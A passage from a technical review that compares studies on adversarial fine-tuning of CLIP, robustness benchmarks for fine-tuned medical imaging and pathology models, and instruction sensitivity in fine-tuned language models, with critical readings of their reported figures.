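- A penalty compares three feature vectors for each image: one from the clean image, one from the attacked image and one from the altered weights. The penalty is the volume of the box that the three vectors span.

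The volume is zero when all three vectors are identical, as intended, but also whenever they lie in one plane. For example, if the attacked image and the altered weights produced the same vector, at right angles to the clean one, the penalty would be almost zero despite a large change in the features.

The table compares GRACE with ordinary fine-tuning, TeCoA and PMG-AFT. PMG-AFT adds a penalty for departing from the original CLIP's predictions. Accuracy under shift is the average of accuracy on a re-creation of the ImageNet test set, on sketches and on renditions.

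| Model | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: attacked | Shift: clean | Shift: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | 63.4% | 0.0% | 55.6% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9% | 0.0% | 56.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 52.5% | 24.4% | 37.2% | 17.3% |
| PMG-AFT | 58.2% | 26.8% | 41.6% | 18.9% |
| GRACE | 74.2% | 25.4% | 54.4% | 20.6% |

GRACE loses 0.7 points of clean ImageNet accuracy compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while TeCoA loses 22.3 points and is slightly less robust than GRACE. The paper's abstract reports that GRACE improves adversarial accuracy by 13.5 points, which understates the change on ImageNet, from 0.0% to 25.4%. The reported gain is smaller because it comes from an average that includes accuracy on unattacked ImageNet-A photographs, where GRACE scored 20.0% and pretrained CLIP scored 32.7%.

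The geometric measurements only partly support the argument. Of the four models that Chopra and colleagues measured, GRACE had the flattest error surface, and its features changed least under attack. Chopra and colleagues also link distance from the pretrained weights to the loss of accuracy on other datasets. But ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights almost as far as TeCoA did (38% of their original size, compared with 47% for TeCoA), and its average accuracy on eight other datasets fell by only 2 points, while TeCoA's fell by 21. The loss must therefore also depend on what the model learns during fine-tuning.

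The robustness scores may be too high because Chopra and colleagues used only one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, a standard robustness test.

### Adversarial training with CLIP's own loss

A second paper called *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of Goyal and colleagues to adversarial training. TeCoA trains CLIP to classify labelled images, whereas this paper's method, AdvFLYP, keeps the pretraining loss and uses a million captioned images from the web. The attack alters all the images in a batch together so that they no longer match their own captions, and training updates only the image encoder to restore the match.

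They trained with a budget of 1/255 and measured average accuracy on 14 datasets that the models had not trained on.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | 62.0% | 0.1% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 33.9% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP with two penalties | 55.8% | 37.7% |

One penalty keeps the features of attacked images close to those of clean images and those of the original CLIP. Used alone, it raised AdvFLYP's clean accuracy to 57.5% but hardly changed its robustness. The other penalty does the same for the model's predictions, and it mainly raised robust accuracy.

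The choice of data mattered at least as much as the loss. When Xing and colleagues used the pretraining loss on ImageNet, with captions made from the class names, robust accuracy was 31.2%, slightly below TeCoA's. Richer captions for the same images helped, but less than the web data did. Training on web data also led to lower accuracy on ImageNet itself, where the full version of AdvFLYP scored 52.4% on clean images, compared with 61.7% for PMG-AFT, which trained on ImageNet. A developer who cares about one specialised field may therefore do better by training on attacked images from that field, though these experiments didn't test this.

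Fu and colleagues' method, HPT-GPD, trains one CLIP model to copy a second CLIP model's predictions for attacked images. An attack on one CLIP model often fails against another with a different architecture, so the second model's predictions are still mostly right. Training begins with a stage at a low learning rate. At the start of each later epoch, the method averages the current weights with those from that stage to limit the loss of clean accuracy. On the same 16 datasets, average clean accuracy fell from 59.9% to 57.8%, while accuracy under PGD at 1/255 rose from 17.4% to 35.2%.

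### The price of a robust point

The table compares these methods by dividing the clean accuracy each one loses by the robust accuracy it gains, both measured relative to pretrained CLIP. It uses datasets outside ImageNet for Chopra and colleagues and AutoAttack scores for the other two studies.

| Study | Method | Budget | Clean points lost | Robust points gained | Clean points per robust point |
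|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chopra and colleagues | TeCoA | 4/255 | 20.6 | 20.8 | 0.99 |
| Chopra and colleagues | PMG-AFT | 4/255 | 14.1 | 22.0 | 0.64 |
| Chopra and colleagues | GRACE | 4/255 | −0.3 | 21.1 | None lost |
| Xing and colleagues | TeCoA | 1/255 | 10.7 | 32.1 | 0.33 |
| Xing and colleagues | PMG-AFT | 1/255 | 7.8 | 33.8 | 0.23 |
| Xing and colleagues | AdvFLYP with two penalties | 1/255 | 6.2 | 37.7 | 0.16 |
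| Fu and colleagues | PMG-AFT | 1/255 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 1.22 |
| Fu and colleagues | HPT-GPD | 1/255 | 2.1 | 9.7 | 0.22 |

Within each study, the newer method loses less clean accuracy per point of robust accuracy gained than the older ones, but comparing this ratio across studies is much less informative. TeCoA loses three times as much clean accuracy per robust point at 4/255 as at 1/255, because the larger perturbation budget reduces clean accuracy more and leaves fewer attacked images that the model can still classify correctly.

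The amount of clean accuracy a model loses per point of robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack used to test it. AdvFLYP with both penalties loses 6.2 points of clean accuracy regardless of the attack. Its robust accuracy falls from 37.7% at 1/255 to 20.4% at 2/255 and 4.0% at 4/255, so the clean accuracy lost per point of robust accuracy rises from 0.16 points to 0.30 and then to about 1.6.

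Comparisons at the same perturbation budget can also be unfair. PMG-AFT appears twice at 1/255, with tradeoff values of 0.23 and 1.22. Xing and colleagues trained it on ImageNet, while Fu and colleagues used the smaller TinyImageNet, and their test datasets differ. Their attacks also seem to differ in strength. Under ten-step PGD at 1/255, pretrained CLIP scored 0.8% on CIFAR-10 in one study and 42.2% in the other.

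The type of attack can matter more than the training method. Xing and colleagues also tested TGA-ZSR, which uses text to guide the model's attention. It scored 37.9% under PGD and 0.07% under AutoAttack. HPT-GPD had a similar drop on PCAM, a set of tissue images and the only medical dataset in these studies. It scored 58.1% on clean images, 58.2% under PGD and 0.9% under AutoAttack. The clean score is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

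## Benchmarks of fine-tuned medical imaging models

Benchmarks of medical imaging models mostly test robustness to accidental image damage, such as blur from a moving patient, and to differences between scanners or laboratories. These tests are closer to hospital conditions than attacks on ImageNet are, but their results differ on which fine-tuning methods are the most robust.

### Five fine-tuning strategies for segmentation

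In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 40 kinds of perturbation. Twelve are general, such as noise, blur, compression and rotation. The other 28 imitate faults of particular imaging methods, such as streaks from metal implants in CT scans and reflections in endoscopy.

To make the perturbations comparable, they were matched by structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. For each perturbation, software searches for settings that bring the score into one of five ranges, from 0.90–0.98 at the mildest level to 0.50–0.59 at the most severe. Equal similarity doesn't guarantee equal difficulty. A slight rotation changes most of an image's pixels but hides nothing, while a reflection covering a small polyp changes few pixels and may hide the answer.

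The main experiment concerns segmentation, in which a model marks the pixels that belong to a structure such as a tumour. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, two medical versions of the general-purpose Segment Anything Model, on images of skin lesions, brain tumours, polyps, and the optic disc and cup in the eye. They scored each result by its overlap with the correct region:

overlap = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in either region)

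If the true and predicted regions have 1,000 pixels each and share 900, the overlap is 900/1,100, or 0.82.

Full fine-tuning lost 0.025 of overlap and LoRA lost 0.048, averaged over both models and all perturbations. Cui and colleagues conclude that parameter-efficient methods may reduce robustness, and describe a clear tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness. The next table shows their results averaged over the five segmentation tasks. These averages differ from the paper's own by up to 0.005.

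| Model | Strategy | Clean overlap | Loss under general perturbations | Loss under medical perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM | Full fine-tuning | 0.910 | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| MedSAM | Encoder only | 0.899 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| MedSAM | Decoder only | 0.898 | 0.019 | 0.027 |
| MedSAM | LoRA | 0.833 | 0.026 | 0.037 |
| SAM-Med2D | Full fine-tuning | 0.896 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| SAM-Med2D | Adapter | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
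| SAM-Med2D | Encoder only | 0.868 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| SAM-Med2D | Decoder only | 0.861 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| SAM-Med2D | LoRA | 0.767 | 0.053 | 0.057 |

These results don't show a tradeoff between the strategies. Full fine-tuning had the highest clean overlap on both models and, averaged over all tests, lost the least overlap. LoRA had the lowest clean overlap and lost the most. Compared with LoRA, full fine-tuning's only disadvantage is that it takes more computation. The only hint of a tradeoff is on MedSAM, where training just the encoder or the decoder lost 0.002 less overlap than full fine-tuning under general perturbations but had about 0.01 lower clean overlap.

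LoRA's weakness also varies by model and task. On MedSAM, it comes entirely from the optic disc, where LoRA lost 0.048 under general perturbations and 0.084 under medical ones. On the other four tasks, LoRA lost an average of 0.020 and 0.025, slightly less than the 0.024 and 0.027 for full fine-tuning. On SAM-Med2D, LoRA lost more than full fine-tuning on four of the five tasks under each kind of perturbation.

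All the strategies used a learning rate of 0.0001, which the experiments on learning rate suggest is probably too low for LoRA. LoRA had the lowest clean overlap on every task with both models. Even training the decoder alone did better, by 0.065 on MedSAM and 0.094 on SAM-Med2D. By contrast, the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) reports a study in which applying LoRA to the Segment Anything encoder beat decoder-only training by almost 14 points on a similar measure of overlap. LoRA may therefore have been undertrained in the benchmark, which could explain its larger losses.

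Cui and colleagues also report that medical perturbations do disproportionate damage. They base this on medical perturbations making up nine of the 15 most harmful types, but the segmentation tests used only 19 types, so the top 15 includes most of them. On average, medical perturbations reduced MedSAM's performance more than general ones did under every strategy in the table, but they reduced SAM-Med2D's performance less under every strategy except LoRA.

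### Visual grounding

The largest losses in *MedFM-Robust* are in visual grounding, where a model reads a question and draws a box around the structure it refers to. MedGemma, Google's medical model for images and text, had an accuracy of 65.4% on clean images and 22.3% on perturbed ones after fine-tuning with LoRA. Its successor, MedGemma-1.5, fell from 69.2% to 29.0%. These losses of 43 and 40 points exceed the 32.9 points the paper reports for the most damaging single perturbation, so the figures must average over different models or severities.

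Part of the loss may come from the scoring. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the correct box is at least 0.5. If damage to the image reduces the overlap from 0.55 to 0.45, the answer changes from correct to incorrect even though the box has barely moved, while the segmentation score would fall by only 0.10.

Cui and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes models better at a task but less robust, whereas untuned models keep the stability of their pretraining. The grounding test can't establish this, because it has no fully fine-tuned model for comparison and the general-purpose models, tested without fine-tuning, scored only 0% to 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a clear exception in their other results, since they did not fine-tune it and its score still fell from 67.0% to 30.9% on multiple-choice questions about medical images.

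### The opposite ranking in image classification

*MoPET* (Doerrich, Würtinger and colleagues, 2026) found that LoRA was among the methods most robust to image corruption. The paper proposes a way to combine many small adapters in one model, but its corruption tests compare simpler methods. It fine-tuned three general-purpose image networks, CLIP, DINO and DINOv3, using only clean images from 12 medical datasets, including blood cells, chest X-rays and breast ultrasound. Each test image had a chance of being left clean; otherwise, it received one randomly chosen corruption at a random strength.

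Besides LoRA and full fine-tuning, they tested three methods:

- BOFT multiplies the pretrained weights by trainable matrices that act like rotations.
- FourierFT builds the change to each weight matrix from 1,000 trainable frequencies.
- AdaptFormer adds small adapter modules.

| Method | CLIP: clean | CLIP: drop | DINO: clean | DINO: drop | DINOv3: clean | DINOv3: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
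| LoRA | 88.0% | 6.2 | 88.1% | 6.1 | 89.0% | 5.0 |
| BOFT | 87.4% | 7.1 | 87.3% | 6.8 | 88.6% | 6.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.8% | 7.7 | 84.8% | 7.1 | 86.5% | 4.5 |
| FourierFT | 84.6% | 9.7 | 85.4% | 8.2 | 86.7% | 6.6 |
| AdaptFormer | 82.8% | 14.8 | 82.1% | 19.9 | 79.8% | 29.9 |

LoRA had the smallest drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images on CLIP and DINO. On DINOv3, full fine-tuning's drop was half a point smaller than LoRA's, but LoRA was still more accurate on corrupted images, at about 84% compared with 82%, because its clean accuracy was higher.

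AdaptFormer lost a median of 19.3 points, but this may reflect poor training more than a weakness of adapters. On all five datasets for which Doerrich and colleagues report both methods with DINOv3, AdaptFormer was less accurate on clean images than linear probing. On breast ultrasound it scored 73.3%, compared with 73.1% for always giving the more common answer. The adapters probably damaged the network's features, since linear probing leaves the network unchanged and did better. Their position may have contributed, because this experiment put them in the attention layers, whereas the original AdaptFormer puts them beside the feed-forward layers.

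### What could explain the clash

The two studies differ in so many ways that neither refutes the other, but their data suggest that training quality is the most likely cause of the conflict over LoRA. The method that lost the most under perturbation (LoRA in one study, AdaptFormer in the other) was also the weakest or close to the weakest on clean images. The learning rates are consistent with this explanation. Doerrich and colleagues raised the rate from 0.0001 to 0.001 for LoRA and the other small-update methods but kept 0.0001 for full fine-tuning of DINOv3, while Cui and colleagues used 0.0001 for everything. Repeating Cui and colleagues' LoRA runs at 0.001 would be an easy way to test the explanation.

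The task may matter too. A classifier gives one answer per image, and small changes to its features don't affect that answer unless they change which class scores highest. Segmentation requires a decision for every pixel, and small changes can easily flip the labels of pixels near the edge of a structure. LoRA's limited changes might be enough to recognise a disease but too small to trace its outline reliably under noise. Nobody has tested this by using one network for both tasks, and LoRA's good results on Segment Anything in other work are evidence against it.

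The starting networks also differ. MedSAM and SAM-Med2D had already been trained on medical images, while CLIP and the two DINO networks had been trained on general ones. Within each study, changing the network changed the size of LoRA's advantage or disadvantage. Replacing SAM-Med2D with MedSAM removed most of LoRA's extra loss under general perturbations, and replacing CLIP with DINOv3 moved full fine-tuning from third to first in the ranking by size of drop.

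Full fine-tuning might overfit when training images are scarce. In the *MoPET* experiments with DINOv3, it scored 11.6 points lower than LoRA on clean retinal photographs, with 1,080 training images, and about a point higher on colon tissue, with a much larger training set. But full fine-tuning also won on the segmentation datasets, which were fairly small, at 900 to 5,977 images.

Other work on clean medical images also gives no simple rule about data size. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) calls the disagreement over parameter-efficient methods in medical imaging unresolved and cites a skin-lesion experiment in which LoRA overtook full fine-tuning once the training set was cut to about 80% of its full size. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, cites a study with the opposite pattern, in which LoRA was slightly worse with one labelled scan and slightly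 better with ten or thirty. The review finds no steady relationship between the number of parameters updated and how well a model performs or generalises.

The choice of score explains little of the disagreement between the two sets of results on LoRA. In the segmentation benchmark, LoRA came last by clean overlap, perturbed overlap, and both absolute and relative loss of overlap. In the classification tests, it had the highest accuracy on corrupted images on all three networks, and its rank depended on the score only on DINOv3. The sizes of the losses can't be compared across the two because a drop of 0.05 in overlap isn't equivalent to a drop of 5 points in accuracy, and the corruptions differ in strength.

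### Few-shot tuning from a model close to guessing

In *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025) tested whether a small amount of fine-tuning on clean images improves performance on corrupted ones. They started from BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on 15 million images and captions from biomedical papers. Their method, RobustMedCLIP, adds rank-16 LoRA matrices to the image encoder and trains them on up to 10% of the available images. They tested it on ten medical datasets with seven corruptions, such as noise, motion blur and altered contrast, at five strengths.

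Fine-tuning raised average accuracy across the ten datasets from about 33% to 64% on clean images and from about 32% to 53% on corrupted ones. The gap between the two grew from less than one percentage point to 11, but this increase is misleading because the model started close to guessing. Before fine-tuning, BiomedCLIP scored 8.6% on clean images and 8.3% on corrupted ones in the blood cell dataset, which has eight classes.

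Imam and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each model's errors relative to those of the original CLIP:

corruption error = 100 × (the model's error rate) / (CLIP's error rate)

"On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models: Are they Truly Generalizable?" adds up a model's errors over the five strengths of each image corruption, divides the sum by a baseline model's, and averages the results over all corruptions. Lower scores are better. On blood cell images, BiomedCLIP scored 112 and RobustMedCLIP scored 70.

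This score can also mislead because CLIP may not have learned the task. On one set of retinal photographs with two possible answers, CLIP scored between 78% and 79% whatever the corruption, and BiomedCLIP scored about 21%. These scores add up to roughly 100%, as they would if each model gave nearly every image the same answer and the two models chose opposite answers. Corruption would not affect the accuracy of a model that always gives the same answer. RobustMedCLIP's accuracy fell from 79.4% on clean images to 71.6% on corrupted ones, and it received a poor corruption error of 134 partly because its answers depended on the image.

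The blood-cell results for different amounts of training data include one step that looks like a real tradeoff.

| Share of training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46.4% | 31.2% |
| 3% | 66.5% | 32.2% |
| 7% | 73.3% | 44.8% |
| 10% | 80.1% | 42.7% |

Training on 10% of the images instead of 7% raised clean accuracy by 6.8 points and lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 2.1 points. The paper does not report how much results varied between runs, so the small drop could be due to chance. Over the whole range, more clean data improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted images, but much more on clean ones.

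Fine-tuning reduced accuracy on RetinaMNIST, where the task is to grade eye disease on a five-step scale. Accuracy fell from 18.0% to 12.8% on clean images and from 21.5% to 14.1% on corrupted ones. Imam and colleagues didn't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, so their results can't settle the disagreement between the two larger studies.

### Teaching pathology models to ignore the scanner

Pathology images are scans of thin, stained slices of tissue, and their colours and sharpness depend on the staining recipe and the scanner as well as on the disease. A pathology encoder turns small square tiles of these images into features, which a simpler model uses for tasks such as finding tumours. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 such encoders on tissue from 34 medical centres and found that all were sensitive to differences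 between centres. Less robust features led to major diagnostic errors in the models built on them.

Their benchmark, PathoROB, measures this with a robustness index. For each tile, software finds the k tiles with the most similar features and counts two kinds of neighbour:

- S, the number with the same tissue class from a different centre
- D, the number with a different tissue class from the same centre

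The index adds up these counts over all tiles:

robustness index = (total S) / (total S + total D)

Suppose a tumour tile from Utrecht has 11 neighbours: eight tumour tiles from Utrecht, two tumour tiles from Nijmegen and one normal tile from Utrecht. The first eight don't count, because they match the tile in both tissue type and centre. The two Nijmegen tiles give S = 2 and the normal tile gives D = 1, so this tile alone would score 0.67. An index near 1 means that the features group tiles by biology, and an index near 0 means that they group them by centre. An earlier paper, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), defined the index as a ratio that can exceed 1, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

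Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, fine-tuned ten encoders to make them less sensitive to differences in scanner and stain, which raised the average index from 0.72 to 0.87. They also measured performance on three other benchmarks. HEST measures how well predicted gene activity correlates with measured activity. Patho-Bench averages scores over tasks on whole slides, such as predicting mutations and survival. THUNDER adds up an encoder's ranks in six tests on tiles, so a lower total is better.

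| Encoder | Robustness index | HEST | Patho-Bench | THUNDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 0.76 → 0.91 | 0.414 → 0.429 | 55.6 → 57.3 | 26 → 20 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.395 → 0.417 | 54.6 → 58.0 | 70 → 34 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.415 → 0.429 | 54.4 → 56.8 | 68 → 41 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.89 → 0.92 | 0.420 → 0.418 | 54.0 → 55.8 | 40 → 29 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 → 0.92 | 0.403 → 0.414 | 55.4 → 56.8 | 43 → 32 |
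| AquaViT | 0.79 → 0.88 | 0.405 → 0.406 | 56.2 → 57.1 | 60 → 60 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.62 → 0.89 | 0.388 → 0.410 | 54.5 → 56.7 | 78 → 52 |
| H0-mini | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.396 → 0.408 | 56.7 → 56.9 | 61 → 65 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 → 0.81 | 0.375 → 0.394 | 54.1 → 55.8 | 97 → 83 |
| Phikon | 0.48 → 0.63 | 0.366 → 0.383 | 53.3 → 55.0 | 83 → 81 |

The exceptions are GenBio-PathFM, which lost 0.002 on HEST, and H0-mini, whose THUNDER total rose from 61 to 65. AquaViT's THUNDER total stayed the same.

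The performance gains are modest. Filiot and colleagues report an average improvement of 43% across the three benchmarks, but that figure is based on the encoders' ranks. When many encoders have similar scores, a small gain can move one past several others. The average HEST correlation rose only from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average Patho-Bench score rose from 54.9 to 56.6.

The ranks also don't show a small tradeoff in UNI2-h, the strongest encoder on THUNDER. Its accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.5% with a linear probe and from 79.8% to 79.5% with few training examples, and its segmentation score fell from 68.1 to 67.6. Its total still improved, mainly because its confidence scores became more reliable and it resisted adversarial attacks better. All ten encoders became more resistant to attack, while linear-probe accuracy rose in six, fell in four, and barely changed on average.

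### Why removing a nuisance signal can help both

In the Tsipras model, robustness reduces accuracy because the non-robust features help predict the label. An encoder can usually discard information about which scanner took an image without losing anything useful, because the scanner is usually unrelated to the label.

In a simple example, a feature equals +1 for tumour and −1 for normal tissue. Scanner A adds 1.5 to it and scanner B subtracts 1.5, and both scan equal numbers of tumour and normal samples.

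| Tissue | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Normal | 0.5 | −2.5 |

A classifier with a single cut-off can get at most 75% of these slides right. With a cut-off of 1, for example, it misses every tumour from scanner B, and rescanning a tumour slide on the other scanner changes its answer. Removing the scanner's contribution improves both accuracy and robustness, because a cut-off of 0 then classifies every slide correctly on both scanners.

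The result changes if the scanner predicts the diagnosis. Suppose a cancer centre uses scanner A and a screening clinic uses scanner B, so that 90% of A's slides and 10% of B's contain tumours. A model that uses only the scanner signal is right 90% of the time at those two sites. If the tissue is hard to read, removing that signal could lower accuracy there while raising it at other hospitals. The tradeoff would then appear only on a test set from the original sites.

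Filiot and colleagues offer a similar explanation and show that fine-tuning changed the features of Phikon-v2 as this explanation predicts. They grouped tiles from five Dutch centres by their features and measured how well the groups matched the tiles' true labels for medical centre and presence of cancer, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. Before fine-tuning, the score was 0.46 for medical centre and 0.00 for cancer. Afterwards, the scores were 0.01 and 0.67. None of the five centres had contributed to the fine-tuning data.

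A second test suggests that the change goes deep into the network. It used features from each layer of H-Optimus-0 in turn to search for images of the same piece of tissue from different scanners. The fine-tuned encoder reached a given search quality about eight layers earlier than the original, and its final score rose from about 0.91 to 0.99. Neither test proves that the reorganised features caused the better performance, because fine-tuning may also have improved the encoders in other ways.

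### What the robustness index misses

*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) identifies three flaws in the index. The index counts neighbours without accounting for how close they are, gives one score for a whole dataset, and leaves out any tile whose nearest neighbours include neither S nor D. On Camelyon, a set of lymph-node images, only 10% to 46% of tiles counted, depending on the encoder. The index used the 11 nearest neighbours, but the first informative one was typically around the 149th.

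About 70% of the average gain that Filiot and colleagues report comes from Camelyon, where the mean index rose by 0.29, from 0.52 to 0.81. It rose by only 0.06 and 0.07 on the other two datasets. Camelyon is also the dataset where the index covers the fewest tiles, at least for the original encoders.

Grisi and colleagues propose a margin that gives every tile a score:

margin = (d_D − d_S) / (d_D + d_S)

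Here d_S is the average distance to the five nearest tiles of kind S, and d_D is the average distance to the five nearest of kind D. A negative margin means the medical centre matters more than the biology for that tile. All 20 pathology encoders tested had such tiles. On Camelyon, 13% of tiles had a zero or negative margin with Virchow2, the best encoder by median margin, and 99% did with Hibou-L, the worst. A high average can therefore hide a group of patients for whom the encoder is unreliable. The fine-tuned encoders weren't tested, so it isn't known whether fine-tuning shrinks that group.

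The index is still informative. Its ranking of encoders on Camelyon had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking by median margin. In a more practical test, Grisi and colleagues trained linear probes on data in which the medical centre increasingly predicted the diagnosis, then measured how much accuracy fell on a controlled test set. Encoders with a higher index lost less accuracy, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 across three datasets.

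The index describes a model's features, but hospitals also need to know about errors in its predictions. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether predictions of survival or biomarkers remain reliable when the scanner changes. The later journal version of PathoROB, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), assesses the robustness of outputs separately from that of features. Such a test is needed even for models that perform well overall. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* examined models that detect a genetic feature of bowel cancer and found that robustness to staining was only partly correlated with predictive performance.

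### How much of the recipe is public

Filiot and colleagues call their method lightweight and say it needs no labels, but they don't describe the loss function, the training images, the learning rate or which parameters they updated. Their results show that fine-tuning can improve robustness and performance together, but not which choices made that possible.

Waiv, the company that developed the method, released two of the ten fine-tuned encoders in July 2026, Mascaret (based on Midnight-12k) and Phaet (based on Phikon-v2). Academic researchers can apply for access to Mascaret for non-commercial use, and its model card includes code for running it but not for training it. Outsiders can therefore test the released encoders' performance but can't reproduce the fine-tuning or apply it to another encoder.

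Other groups have described their methods more openly. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) presents SPECTRA, which trains LoRA matrices on images of the same tissue from several scanners and stains. Its contrastive loss pulls the features of matching tiles together and needs no diagnostic labels. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) add a contrastive loss while training a task-specific model and report less scanner bias. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) train a variant of LoRA on strongly altered images and find fewer traces of the source dataset in models that use this variant.

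Choosing training slides more carefully may also improve a laboratory's model robustness. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology* studied soft-tissue tumours with controlled staining and scanning, and found that several pathology models were particularly robust when training included a small number of slides with varied stains.

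## Language models tested before and after fine-tuning

Running the same test on a language model before and after fine-tuning is the most direct way to find out what fine-tuning does to it. The two versions have the same architecture, size and pretraining, so any difference between their scores comes from fine-tuning or chance. Scores from two separately developed models can also differ because of architecture, size and pretraining.

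Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning measures the combined effect of the training setup, including the data, the learning rate and the prompt format. Isolating the effect of each requires further runs that change one at a time, repeated to show how much the results vary by chance.

### Rewording the instruction

*When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) applied this design to web search. The model reads a query and a passage and labels the passage "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". Developers often fine-tune such a model with one fixed instruction, and Choi asked whether this makes the model more or less sensitive to other wordings of the instruction.

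Choi tested each model with ten paraphrases of the instruction, none identical to a training instruction, and defined instruction sensitivity as the standard deviation of the ten scores. The score is nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results. Choi trained the models using LoRA on 10,000 query-passage pairs, with three runs per condition. Instruction A describes the task briefly, and instruction B adds a detailed definition of relevance. All the models had already learned to follow instructions in general, so "before" means before training on this task.

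| Qwen3 model | Training instruction | Average score: before | Average score: after | Sensitivity: before | Sensitivity: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | A | 0.375 | 0.524 | 0.0905 | 0.0265 |
| 1.7B | B | 0.375 | 0.502 | 0.0905 | 0.0299 |
| 4B | A | 0.638 | 0.724 | 0.0332 | 0.0143 |
| 4B | B | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.0332 | 0.0152 |
| 8B | A | 0.710 | 0.741 | 0.0126 | 0.0086 |
| 8B | B | 0.710 | 0.729 | 0.0126 | 0.0189 |

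In the two smaller models, accuracy rose and sensitivity fell by 54% to 71%, so there was no tradeoff. Training helped the weakest wordings most. After training with instruction A, the 1.7B model scored 0.480 with its worst wording, slightly above the 0.475 it had scored with its best wording before training.

A likely reason is that, before fine-tuning, a model needs the instruction to identify the task. After training on thousands of examples of the same task, it can do so from the query and passage alone, so the wording of the instruction matters less. Choi's experiments don't test this explanation.

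At 8B, neither change in sensitivity is statistically reliable. The 95% interval runs from −0.0151 to +0.0032 for instruction A and from −0.0073 to +0.0166 for B. But the difference between the two trained models, 0.0103, is reliable: its interval is 0.0021 to 0.0173, and it has the same direction in all three runs. This is possible because both changes are measured from the same starting value, whose uncertainty cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. A third instruction, which also states criteria for relevance, differed from A by almost the same amount.

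Half of the variance under instruction B comes from one paraphrase, which begins with the bare question "Does the passage answer the query?" Its score fell from 0.702 to 0.690, while most of the others rose. A model trained with a long definition may come to rely on one in the prompt. But instruction B is both longer and stricter than A, so the experiment can't show which property matters.

Model size doesn't fully explain the results either. Mistral-7B started with a sensitivity of 0.0174, higher than that of Qwen3-8B, so it had more room to improve. Its sensitivity fell only to 0.0165 with instruction A and 0.0155 with B. Choi used the same learning rate, 0.00002, for every model. That is low for LoRA, so some models may have learned less than others.

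### Writing an answer or choosing one

Choi's second experiment shows that whether a tradeoff appears can depend on the scoring method. Choi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to judge whether a product matches a shopper's search, then scored the same models in two ways. In free generation, the model writes its answer and software reads the label from the text. In forced choice, software calculates the probability of each complete label and picks the more probable one.

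The two methods can disagree even when the model always writes a valid label. Suppose a model writes "Irrelevant" in two pieces, "Ir" and "relevant". "Ir" has a probability of 50%, and "relevant" has a probability of 90% after "Ir", so the complete label has a probability of 45%. "Relevant", written as one piece, has a probability of 48%. Free generation starts with the most probable piece, "Ir", and produces "Irrelevant", while forced choice picks "Relevant".

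| Measure | Before | After training with the first wording | After training with the tenth wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free generation | 65.6% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| Accuracy, forced choice | 65.5% | 67.4% | 67.2% |
| Sensitivity, free generation | 1.21 points | 1.41 points | 1.71 points |
| Sensitivity, forced choice | 1.36 points | 1.19 points | 1.38 points |

When tested with free generation, fine-tuning seems to have made the model more accurate but more sensitive to wording. Forced choice shows the same gain in accuracy but little change in sensitivity. Formatting errors can't explain the disagreement, because 99.8% of the generated answers were valid labels. Chance can't be ruled out, because Choi gives no confidence intervals for these changes.

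The ten test wordings include the two that Choi used for training, and a model tends to do especially well on the wording it trained on. When that wording is excluded, the spread of the average free-generation scores falls after fine-tuning from 1.27 to 0.84 points for the model trained with the first wording, but still rises from 1.24 to 1.49 points for the model trained with the tenth. Part of the apparent tradeoff is therefore better performance on the training wording.

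Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), also found that forced choice hides sensitivity to the prompt. When software picked the most probable answer from a list, the gap between the best and worst prompts shrank in all four models tested. On Qwen3-8B, most training methods became statistically indistinguishable. Sadrieh prefers free generation because deployed models usually have to write an answer without a list of options. But scoring by probability is closer to actual use for a search engine that ranks passages by probability, as in Choi's first experiment.

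### Damaged descriptions of programming tasks

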